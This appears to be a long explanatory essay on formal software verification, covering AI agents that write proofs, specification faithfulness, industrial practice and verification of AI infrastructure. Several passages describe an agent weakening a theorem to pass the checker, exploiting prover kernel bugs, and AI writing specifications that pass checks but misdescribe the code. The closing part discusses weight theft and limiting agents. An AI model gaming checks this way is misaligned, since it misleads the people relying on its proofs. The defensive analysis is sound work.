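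5. **Count the people.** Almost half of seL4's proof effort went on tools and libraries, so check which of these already exist for the language and processor in question. With a largely automatic prover, Airbus trained ordinary developers in 12 days. A proof in Isabelle or Rocq needs specialists, and at least one of them has to stay after the first release, or the proof will soon describe a version that nobody uses.

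If even the lower estimate is too high, the team can prove a weaker property or verify a smaller part of the system. If the team cut the maintenance budget instead, it would end up with a proof about an old version of the code.

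## Using AI to write the proofs

In 2026 AI agents began to write proofs about real software far faster than specialists had. These agents are language models that can run a proof assistant, read its error messages and try again. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how agents helped them verify a kernel about three-quarters the size of seL4 in 102 days. Galois' earlier post *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

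### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Most of these projects divide the work in roughly the same way:

1. People write a specification, or approve one that an agent has drafted. They also approve the model of the processor or programming language that the proof will use.
2. Agents look for invariants, divide the theorem into lemmas and write the proofs in Rocq or Lean.
3. The proof assistant's kernel checks every step. If it rejects one, the agent reads the error and tries something else.

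If an agent relies on a false lemma or skips a case, the kernel rejects the proof and the team loses some computing time. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

A wrong specification has no such safeguard. Suppose an agent has to prove that a function returns the largest number in any list, but the function crashes on an empty list. The agent should report a bug, but it could instead add the condition "if the list is not empty" to the theorem. The kernel would accept the proof because the new theorem is true, but the program would still crash on an empty list. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

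Teams therefore stop the agent from changing the theorem. Axiom, which has built a proof-writing agent, uses Lean's comparator to check that the theorem the agent proved matches the one people approved. Someone still has to judge whether the approved theorem is the right one.

The kernel also matters more than it did when people wrote the proofs. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on the contrived input that exploited this year's faults in Lean's kernel, but an agent that will try anything the checker might accept could find it. A presentation from Lean (2026) recommends using independent kernels, because disagreements between them expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. This is not a complete defence, since two such kernels accepted one of September's false proofs.

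### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. For each library, developers have written small test programs that pass generated data to a function, such as one that reads a file format. A crash reveals a bug. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a method for turning these tests into theorems. The company developed the method with the verification firm Theorem. Each theorem covers every input to the test program, not just those the fuzzer generates.

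This method also avoids most of the work of writing a specification, because the test program already defines what counts as a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude worked on 239 test programs across 123 libraries and proved that each compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks.

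OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. Machine code has no named variables or types, so a proof about it has to track registers and memory addresses.

According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is good evidence that agents find bugs that years of fuzzing miss. It doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because agents also find many bugs just by searching code, as OpenAI's agents did in the Linux kernel. The proofs add evidence that no bugs of the same kind remain. Where Claude had to repair a library, that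 evidence applies only to the repaired version, and users of the old version are still exposed to the bugs.

The theorems cover only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, compiled for RISC-V processors, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof covering a complete Linux process that runs an x86 program, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last.

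The property is also weak. A parser that read every number as 0 would satisfy the theorem unless the test program checked the result. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults like this, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to state the rule before a proof can exclude them. Sometimes a published standard already states it, as with the zlib compression format. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows that standard.

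Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no repairs, so other people can check those proofs. Claude could not find proofs for some other programs, whose specifications Anthropic is also publishing, so the 239 successes don't show how often the method works.

### A kernel, its hardware and its users' commands

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students modify in their coursework. Its programmers did not design it for verification. It runs on several processor cores and allows interrupts while kernel code is running. seL4's designers avoided both features to make their proof feasible.

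The proof covers the compiled kernel and the initial contents of the disk, running on a model of a complete RISC-V computer that includes eight cores, devices and power cuts. It implies that if the user types `echo hello world`, the machine can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. This guarantee depends on nearly everything in the kernel, including memory management, disk access and interrupt handling. Because the proof is about the compiled code, the compiler does not have to be trusted.

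The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also exposed a bug in the official RISC-V model, which a standards body maintains and on which the proof depends, and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean.

The theorem limits only what the system may print, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 is enough to show that it does print. They have not proved that every process keeps making progress. Nor have they proved that one process cannot learn another's secrets, a property that seL4's confidentiality theorem addresses. Their theorem also assumes particular rules about the order in which one core's writes to memory become visible to other cores.

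People played a large part in the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to inspect the proofs.

The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, a ratio of about 240, compared with 19 for seL4. But if the two authors worked on nothing else for 102 days, it took a little over half a person-year, while seL4's correctness proof took 20.5 person-years including its tools. The comparison is rough because the two teams proved different properties and the xv6 project could build on an existing logic and processor model. Even so, the length of a proof no longer indicates how much human work it took.

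### Signal's encrypted messages

A sound encryption protocol doesn't protect messages if the program implementing it reuses an old key, and a program that never crashes can still leak them all. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind connected the protocol and program levels for libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal. One agent drafts specifications under human guidance, and a team of agents writes proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The proofs cover unmodified code compiled for 64-bit Arm processors.

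The agents proved four security properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** an attacker cannot successfully pose as one of the two people.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft of keys, the conversation can become secure again.

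Signal gets the last two from a mechanism called a ratchet. It calculates each new key from the previous one with a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so a thief cannot work backwards to old keys. The two phones also periodically mix in fresh secrets that the thief does not know.

These properties depend on assumptions about cryptography. Chaudhuri and colleagues use two standard kinds of proof. Symbolic proofs treat operations such as encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Computational proofs allow the attacker to run any reasonably fast algorithm. They derive security from the assumption that certain problems are too hard for any such algorithm. If someone found a fast way to solve one of those problems, the theorem would still be valid, but it would no longer guarantee security.

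The proofs also leave out much of what people use in the app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover only a small program built around libsignal's code for one-to-one conversations.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks. Chaudhuri and colleagues give a total of about 6.5 million lines of Lean, but the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says "over three million". The larger figure works out to about 250 lines of proof for each of the 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the processor model.

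People can read 26,000 lines, but a subtle mistake is hard to find in that much text. seL4's specification in 2009 had about 4,900 lines. Part of the 26,000 describes the Arm processor, so other projects can reuse that part and find errors in it.

The team also tested whether its specifications could detect real faults. According to Schock, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and both times the system proved the copy insecure. The check is useful because a specification that demanded too little would have let the faulty code pass. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the test can't show whether the specifications omit a requirement nobody has thought of.

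### Models and theorems that pass every check

The projects at Anthropic, MIT and Google DeepMind all proved statements about compiled programs. In many smaller projects, an agent instead reads the source code and writes a model of it in Lean or TLA+. If the model is wrong, every proof about it can still succeed.

Tolmach and Klaus collect measurements of how often this happens. The SysMoBench benchmark tests how well language models write TLA+ models of real systems. When asked to model etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep its copies in agreement, Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

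Another error was in an AI-written specification of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader by voting. ZooKeeper's code keeps one vote per server, so a new vote replaces the old one. The specification collected votes in a set and never removed any. If a server switched its vote from A to B, the set would contain both, so a proof about the specification would describe elections that work differently from ZooKeeper's. Across the leading language models, the specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

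One remedy is to test the model against the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Before anyone tries to prove anything about a translated function, the team compares it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then a second agent reviews the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed this process. The proofs cover every input, but the claim that the Lean version matches Python still depends on tests, which can miss rare cases. A translator that follows fixed rules would give a stronger link, because people could prove the rules correct once, or at least correct an error for every program by fixing the rule that caused it.

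A wrong formal model does much less harm when the goal is to find bugs, because a programmer can confirm each suspected bug in the real program. The CPython project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them on faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Tolmach and Klaus also mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise one of the company's code libraries and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts.

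Theorems can be unfaithful too. The FaithformBench study gave AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean some deliberately wrong statements, including this one:

if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51

Since 3^x = 5 and 3^(x+2) is 9 × 3^x, the right answer is 45. A system called Kimina translated the statement but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became a provable theorem. Every specialised translator in the study made unfaithful changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements did so most often.

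In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5% faithfully. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of the translations that compiled were unfaithful. A third study examined AI-written specifications for Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. Some specifications omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures, so review by a second agent is only a partial safeguard.

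These studies show that a specification no person has read may be wrong, even if it compiles and an agent has proved something about it. They don't show that the large proofs about Signal or xv6 are wrong, because people helped write those specifications and FaithformBench's worst results come from specialised mathematical translators. Reviewers can also look for particular faults. For example, asking for one value of x that satisfies 3^x = 5 would have exposed Kimina's mistake.

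### Proofs that nobody reads

One person reading 1,000 lines a day would need almost 500 years to read the 180 million lines that Claude wrote. This doesn't matter for correctness, because the kernel checks them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts this but argues that the definitions, machine models and provers still need outside review, and that these remain large even when a proof is about compiled code.

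Keles also worries about how much software people now call "formally verified." Readers could assume that the theorems about seL4 and CompCert were meaningful because experts had spent years on them and staked their reputations on them, and other researchers had reviewed the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software with that label by a thousand, which is too much to scrutinize in the same way. He wants people to stop using the label and name the properties they have proved.

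Maintenance is harder to judge. A proof about compiled code applies to one exact sequence of instructions, so a new compiler version can invalidate it even if the source code stays the same. Agents can probably repair proofs of this size, which people could not do by hand. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, a bigger change than most software updates would require. Andrews and Zhang recheck all 18,898 of their theorems and lemmas whenever they rebuild the project. But these proofs are new, whereas seL4's engineers have kept theirs up to date for 17 years.

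A team that does not read a proof may also learn less about its code. seL4's developers could simplify the kernel's code because they knew its invariants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked on the intermediate specifications themselves, so they probably kept much of this benefit. A team that approves only the final theorem would have to ask an agent why the team's code works.

### Which costs have fallen

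Most of the labour in older projects went into work that agents can now do. Writing the specifications took only about 2% of the effort for seL4's correctness proof.

Supporting another processor has also become easier. For seL4, each new processor family has meant another long round of proofs. Language models wrote all of Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that supports six instruction sets. Each algorithm has a Lean proof for each instruction set, showing that the assembly code matches the specification and that its running time does not depend on secret data. The library's developers can also use very complicated optimisations, because an agent, rather than a specialist, has to redo the proof.

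Specifications have become easier to write only where something suitable already exists, such as a fuzz test or a published standard. An agent can draft the others, but someone who understands the system has to decide whether they express what its users need. Agents could have proved Certora's two theorems about Balancer's pools in far less time, but that would not have stopped the attackers from taking the money.

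The effort needed to check assumptions about the outside world has hardly changed. Engineers still have to find out whether a processor matches its model, whether a sensor stays within its stated range and whether supporting code, such as the runtime beneath lean-zip, is free of faults.

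## Deciding how much to verify, and why most companies verify little

AI agents can now do much of the work of writing proofs, but that work was only one reason companies verify so little. Engineers also need a property worth proving, tools that someone will keep maintaining, and a manager who expects to benefit. Several cheaper methods catch many of the same faults, so a company has to decide how thoroughly to check each part of a system.

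### What the surveys found

*Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) reported on 62 industrial projects from the previous 25 years. Respondents said formal methods had improved quality in 92% of the projects. On cost, 37% reported a saving, 7% reported an increase, and the rest saw no effect or had no data. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a short review of the same projects by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, lists the move from a first use of formal methods to a second among the remaining challenges.

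*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) surveyed 216 people, about half of them practitioners. Respondents found formal methods useful but hard to use. They rated scaling to large systems as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Between 1 and 2% of the people contacted replied, and experts were over-represented.

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 prominent specialists, and 130 answered. They could each choose up to 12 factors that limit adoption in industry. These are some of their choices:

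| Limiting factor | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods are poorly integrated into industrial development | 66.9% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| The methods cost too much, with no visible immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Development practices change too often | 8.5% |

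These surveys mostly record the opinions of people who already know the methods. A manager who has never considered a proof might give quite different reasons. Huang and colleagues studied systems instead of opinions. They started with 65 candidates and kept 32 that engineers had both verified and deployed. They could confirm that 21 of those were still active. Their sample is also biased, because people seldom publish papers about failed proofs.

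### Six barriers

**Skills.** Huang and colleagues say the key obstacle is that each project needs at least one verification expert. Seven of their project teams thought an average developer would struggle with the technology. Training can be short when the tools do most of the proving, as at Airbus. Engineers on SHOLIS, a system that helps ships' crews judge whether a helicopter can land safely, took a 5-day course in the specification language and a 10-day course in SPARK.

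In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, respondents who planned to use formal methods less named poor tools as their main obstacle. Researchers earn promotion by publishing new results, and many of the experts Garavel surveyed complained that maintaining a tool brings neither credit nor funding. Those experts were split on who should build professional tools, with 38.5% choosing academia and 36.2% industry. Microsoft retired VCC, the tool developed to verify its Hyper-V virtual-machine software, and Huang and colleagues could not establish why.

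Huang and colleagues conclude that cost is the main barrier, yet only about a quarter of Garavel's experts selected it. Nearly three-quarters of those experts expected the methods to pay for themselves immediately or in the medium term. The two findings are compatible if the company pays for the proof now and saves money later by avoiding failures that nobody can count. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* says a traditional proof can take up to ten times as much effort as building the system. The correctness proof for the seL4 kernel took about nine times as much work as the kernel itself.

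**Missing specifications.** Cryptography is well suited to verification because public standards define what the code must compute. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning such standards into Lean specifications that closely follow their text. Most business software has no comparable document, and its owners often learn what they want by watching people use it. Huang and colleagues found no deployed application with a verified graphical interface.

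**Changing requirements.** Respondents to both later surveys worried little about change. Those in Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey rated maintaining proofs as the least difficult obstacle, which is surprising given seL4's experience with reply capabilities. One explanation is that many of them use model checkers, which can be rerun after a change. Respondents who used theorem provers rated maintenance as tough more often. Companies whose products change weekly may also be missing from these samples because they never tried verification.

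**Weak liability** gives companies less reason to verify. One expert told Garavel and colleagues that "companies get away with the consequences of their bad development". Software licences commonly exclude most liability, so customers bear much of the cost of a fault. In railways and avionics, however, a customer or regulator can refuse the product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It may change incentives for consumer products, but it does not entitle businesses to compensation for lost revenue.

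The evidence is strongest for skills and tools, which rank high in several samples. It is weakest for liability, since no study here compares similar companies under different rules.

### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more basic objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to others and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They thought this should give the programmer little confidence.

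This argument has held up poorly where it concerns checking the steps of a proof. A proof assistant's kernel checks the last step of a tedious proof as thoroughly as the first, and other people can write independent checkers. The seL4 and CompCert proofs also refute any prediction that proofs about substantial programs would be impractical.

The objection still applies to specifications. A proof checker cannot detect a gap like the one in IronFleet's specification, which allowed repeated requests. People discovered the danger of a future price rise for Ethereum's deposit contract by going through the specification together. This is the social process De Millo and colleagues described, applied to a much shorter text than the proof. It works only if the specification is short and clear enough for people to read.

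### Lighter methods in rising order of effort

**A memory-safe language** prevents most memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, when the program compiles or when it runs. In November 2025 Google reported that such errors accounted for less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019. It had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its faults, but age is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

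Rust still depends on library code that manages memory by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that a public contest to verify the standard library had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, though it had found errors in specifications and documentation. A memory-safe program can also calculate the wrong price or lose an update between reading a record and writing it back.

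**Property-based testing** requires engineers to state something that should be true of every input. For example, if a program writes a document to a file and reads the file back, it should get the same document. A tool generates thousands of documents and reports any that fail. It then removes parts of a failing document until it has a small one that still fails.

**Deterministic simulation** runs all the machines of a distributed system inside one single-threaded program. The simulator controls the clock, the order of steps and the delivery of messages, so it can replay any failure exactly. For the shared counter, it could make both processes read before either writes. Engineers can also simulate faults. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* cites a 2014 study that found that 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems examined began when the system mishandled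 a non-fatal error. Many experienced developers who join AWS have never used deterministic simulation.

**An executable reference model** is a second, much simpler program written to produce the same answers the real code should. Engineers run both on the same inputs and compare the results. This takes more work than stating a few properties, but it can expose any wrong answer that occurs during testing, provided the model is correct.

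**Partial proofs** cover selected properties of selected functions. Amazon's tool Kani needs no annotations to check Rust code for standard safety errors, and it can prove stronger properties as developers add contracts. AWS runs it on every code change to Firecracker, the software that separates customers' virtual machines.

**A full proof** of functional correctness requires a complete specification as well as a proof that engineers keep up to date.

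### ShardStore: a 450-line specification for 44,000 lines of code

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how AWS checked ShardStore, the program that stores S3's data on individual disks. At the time, engineers were still changing ShardStore, and it already held hundreds of petabytes of customers' data. The program had 44,048 lines of Rust. The reference models had 450 lines, about 1% as many, and the code that compares them with the program had another 8,422.

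The models are short because they don't have to be fast. ShardStore finds data through a complicated tree kept partly in memory and partly on disk, but the model of that tree is a plain lookup table. A tool generates random sequences of operations, including reads, writes, clean-ups and restarts, and runs them on both versions. AWS routinely ran tens of millions of sequences before each release.

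After a crash, the tests use a looser comparison and check only that data the program had confirmed as saved survives, since a crash may legitimately lose unconfirmed data. To test concurrent code, the team used one tool that tries every interleaving of small pieces of code and another that samples interleavings of larger ones.

These checks stopped 16 issues before they reached production, two of them errors in the reference models themselves. One could have lost confirmed data. ShardStore puts a two-byte marker at the start of each block of data, followed by a random identifier that it repeats at the end. The fault needed this sequence:

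1. The program writes a block whose closing identifier runs over onto the next page of the disk.
2. A crash loses that page but keeps the previous one. The program has not confirmed the block, so nothing is wrong yet.
3. After restarting, the program writes a new block from the start of the lost page and confirms it.
4. A clean-up scans the disk. It should notice that the old block's two identifiers differ. But the missing end of the old identifier happens to match the marker of the new block, so they look the same.
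5. The clean-up accepts the old block as complete and skips the new one that overlaps it. It then frees the space, and the new block is lost.

A developer found this by running the tests on their own machine before asking anyone to review the change. In another case, the tool reduced a failing test from 61 operations to 6.

Two formal-methods experts worked on the project for nine months and a third for three, or 21 person-months in total. The engineering team then took over most of the work, although none of the engineers had experience with formal methods. The engineers were the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test code. The experts had begun with specialised modelling languages but switched to Rust so that the engineers could maintain the models. The engineers also use the models in place of real components in ordinary tests, which gives them another reason to keep the models current.

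The checks did not cover crashes during concurrent operations, running out of disk space, or much of the code that interprets and routes requests. They also missed a bug they should have found, in code that ran only when data was missing from the cache. Every test used a cache so large that this rarely happened. A reviewer noticed the bug, and the tests found it too after the team made the cache smaller.

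Bornholt and colleagues knew of no bug that had reached production because random testing had missed it. That is encouraging, but the system was still being rolled out gradually, and they don't compare it with a similar system checked in another way.

### Cedar: proofs about a model, tests of the code

Cedar decides whether a user may perform an action, so a wrong answer can expose private data. AWS went further than it did with ShardStore by proving that the reference model has the properties it needs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,673 lines for the model in Lean, 5,714 for the proofs and 15,693 for the production code in Rust.

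A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. One theorem is that Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" policy applies to it, whatever the other policies permit. A validator checks policies before use, and a second theorem is that a policy it accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user, when evaluated on valid data.

The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs that random tests would almost never generate. Random testing of the Rust code, both against the model and against separate properties, exposed 21 more. Some were differences of interpretation, such as the model and the code measuring text length in different units. The team eventually dropped that feature because it confused users.

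Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed.

| Why the tests missed them | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The generator did not produce the rare input needed | 3 | The validator never finished |
| The generator did not systematically produce malformed input | 3 | The policy reader crashed |
| Nobody had tested that interface | 3 | Some policies could not be converted to another format |

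Six of the nine could have been found with broader tests. For the other three, more running time might not have helped.

AWS considered proving the production code correct too. It could have written everything in Lean and compiled it to C, but few programmers know Lean, and engineers would have had to debug the generated C. Tools for verifying Rust code directly could not yet handle much of the standard library. These objections were reasonable in 2024, but Microsoft now verifies Rust code for some cryptographic algorithms, and AI agents have made long proofs much less work.

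AWS chose a full proof for an older authorisation engine. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how engineers wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language built for verification, and compiled it to readable Java. They still compared it with about 10^15 production samples to make sure the specification described how the existing system behaved.

### What more testing can and cannot achieve

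*Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that AWS compares Cedar's code with its model on about 100 million random inputs each night. Suppose one random input in 10 billion triggers a bug. The tests then have about a 1% chance of finding it in a night and about a 97% chance in a year. If only one particular 64-bit number triggers the bug, the chance over a year falls to about one in 500 million. Good input generators improve these odds by favouring unusual values, but only if someone has guessed which values matter.

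Testing may be enough for an accidental fault that rare, because users will probably never meet it either. But an attacker who reads the code can supply the number that triggers it on the first attempt, which is the best argument for formally verifying code that is exposed to attack.

The best argument for lighter methods is that a team can apply them to far more code for the same money. ShardStore's checks took less than two person-years for a program about five times the size of seL4. Ordinary engineers could also extend the checks, which made them more likely to be updated as the code changed.

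A full analysis may find no major faults even where it is justified. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, analysts checked the reactor shutdown software after it was written, an effort that Huang and colleagues put at 250 person-years. They raised about 2,000 comments but found no major fault. The operator had paid mainly for evidence that the software was safe to use, and a shopping site would have little reason to pay for such evidence.

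### Choosing for each part of a system

Few systems need the same level of verification throughout. CoCon, which manages submissions to academic conferences, has a core proved to keep information confidential. During its second conference, a bug in the unproved web interface made it possible to see private information. So a team that proves only the core needs to test the code around it more carefully.

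| Question about the part | Favours a proof | Favours lighter methods |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst failure? | Someone may die, or the loss would far exceed the cost of a proof | Someone has to repeat an order |
| How large is it? | At most a few thousand lines with a clear boundary | Its rules are spread across the whole program |
| How stable is its specification? | It changes every few years | It changes every week |
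| How easily can the owner patch it? | Only through a recall, or not at all | Within minutes, and the damage is reversible |
| Can attackers choose its inputs? | Yes, and a fault would be worth exploiting | No, or they would gain little |

Engineers should first consider how much harm the worst failure could do. If the harm would be small, a proof is rarely worthwhile, however small and stable the code is. If the harm would be severe but the code is large and changes often, they should try to move the decisions that could cause that failure into a small component before they choose a verification tool.

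Take an insulin pump that receives readings from a glucose sensor by radio. An overdose can kill, a recall is slow, and an attacker may be able to send false messages. The code that limits the dose could fit in 1,000 lines and would not need to change when the designers alter the display. At seL4's $362 per line, building and proving it would cost about $360,000, and AI might reduce this considerably.

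The main property would be that the pump never delivers more than the doctor's limit in any hour, whatever the other components request. A pump that delivered nothing would satisfy it, so the team would also need a property requiring an alarm when insulin fails to flow. Neither property protects against a false sensor reading, since a dose below the limit can still be too high for a patient whose blood sugar is already low. The team would have to analyse sensor failures separately and test whether the motor delivers the amount the software commands. If the display and the phone app cannot bypass the limit, a memory-safe language and thorough tests are probably enough for them.

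For a restaurant-booking website, by contrast, a full proof would prevent little harm and would soon be out of date. If two parties reserve the same table, the restaurant apologises and the programmers correct the fault that afternoon. The owners also change the booking rules often, perhaps to allow shared tables or deposits.

A memory-safe language adds little work if the team chooses it at the start. The reference model can be a simple list of tables and bookings, which the tests compare with the real site after random sequences of reservations and cancellations. If several servers accept bookings, the team can use deterministic simulation to look for lost updates that give one table to two parties. It can leave card payments to a specialist company and encrypt the site's traffic with a library that others have already verified. If the site later begins to hold large deposits for restaurants,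 the team should reconsider how much to verify the code that records who owns the money, because a thief could find a fault there worth exploiting.

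## What this history predicts for verifying AI systems

An AI chatbot is largely ordinary engineering. Ordinary software receives requests and returns answers, and ordinary code and chips do the arithmetic. But the answers depend on the model's weights, which may number in the billions. Researchers have proposed proofs about all of these parts, and the industrial record suggests an argument about which proofs will succeed:

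1. In past successes, people could write down the property they wanted to prove.
2. The implementation was small, or large but regular.
3. Engineers could model the environment in which the system worked.
4. The system changed slowly enough for the proofs to keep up.
5. The software and hardware around a trained model can meet these conditions, but the model's general behaviour cannot.
6. Proofs will therefore cover much of what surrounds a model and little of what the model says or does.

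The conclusion could be wrong even if the first five statements are true, because the features that past successes share may only reflect what was practical to verify when people wrote proofs by hand.

### Which conditions cheap proofs remove

A system's size matters much less now that AI agents write proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who used AI agents on consumer subscriptions to build a system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Every layer had some degree of verification. Earlier verified stacks took teams of experts years to build. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others would get the same result.

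A trained model would be hard to verify even if its size did not matter. Its code is short and repeats the same few operations, but nobody chose the weights for a reason that a proof could use. The scheduler in seL4 works because every thread in its queues can run, and a person or an agent can discover that invariant. There may be no comparably short reason why a model refuses one request and answers another. The property to be proved may also be false, in which case no amount of computing could prove it. People keep finding prompts that make models break their rules.

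Frequent change is also less of an obstacle to verification than it was, because AI agents can repair a proof after an ordinary software update. But retraining a model may leave no part of the old proof usable.

Even when proofs take little effort, someone still has to choose a property to prove. The property can be as modest as freedom from run-time errors, but it has to be worth having, as the experience of Balancer's users shows.

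The condition about the environment is harder to meet for some properties than for others. seL4's proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, because it covers only what the kernel allows them to do. Proving that a chatbot's answers never lead to harm would require a model of the people who read them. That leaves the first and third conditions, which affect the parts of an AI system very differently.

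### The software around a model

An inference server runs a trained model for many customers at once, often on the same graphics processor (GPU). *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project that started in 2026 to build such a server with machine-checked guarantees. Its main worries are attacks that stop the service and failures that let one customer's data reach another. The second worry translates into a specification:

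if two runs of the server differ only in what customer A sends, customer B receives the same answers in both

Random numbers count as part of the input, so both runs use the same ones. The closest precedent is seL4's confidentiality theorem, which has the same form.

Real servers would probably violate this property for a harmless reason. To use the GPU efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. That changes the rounding and occasionally a word in B's answer. Engineers would have to either keep the order of additions the same for every group size, which would slow the server somewhat, or prove a weaker property.

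The specification also doesn't cover timing. If the server saves its work on each prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text, B can send a guess and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same words. Spectre also used cache timing to leak data.

Another target is the theft of a model's weights. One useful property limits how fast data can leave:

the server sends out at most 1 gigabyte a day

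If a server can send out at most 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who controls it and hides pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers needs at least 1,000 days to steal 1,000 gigabytes of weights. A small program between the server and the network could enforce this limit, and proving that program correct should be easy. But if 100 servers run the same model, the thief can take a different piece from each and finish in 10 days. The limit has to apply to all the servers together, and someone has to think of that before writing the specification.

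For AI agents that run programs, a team could prove that an agent opens only the files and network connections on an approved list. seL4's capabilities and Amazon's Cedar are good precedents for this. The proof would not show that the list is sensible, and an agent with permission to send email could still do damage by email.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda for the field. It argues that people cannot fully monitor what AI agents do, and that securing even the parts of a system that engineers can define formally would leave agents far fewer ways to exploit it.

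A lot would remain unproved. Even on seL4, the proof would not cover the hardware unit that keeps a GPU within its own memory. GPU drivers would be hard to verify because they are large and change often. Attackers can also steal employees' passwords and keys, as they did from cryptocurrency platforms. A proof about the server would still be useful, because attackers choose the server's inputs, and an agent inside it may search for faults more persistently than any human user.

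### The arithmetic and the chips

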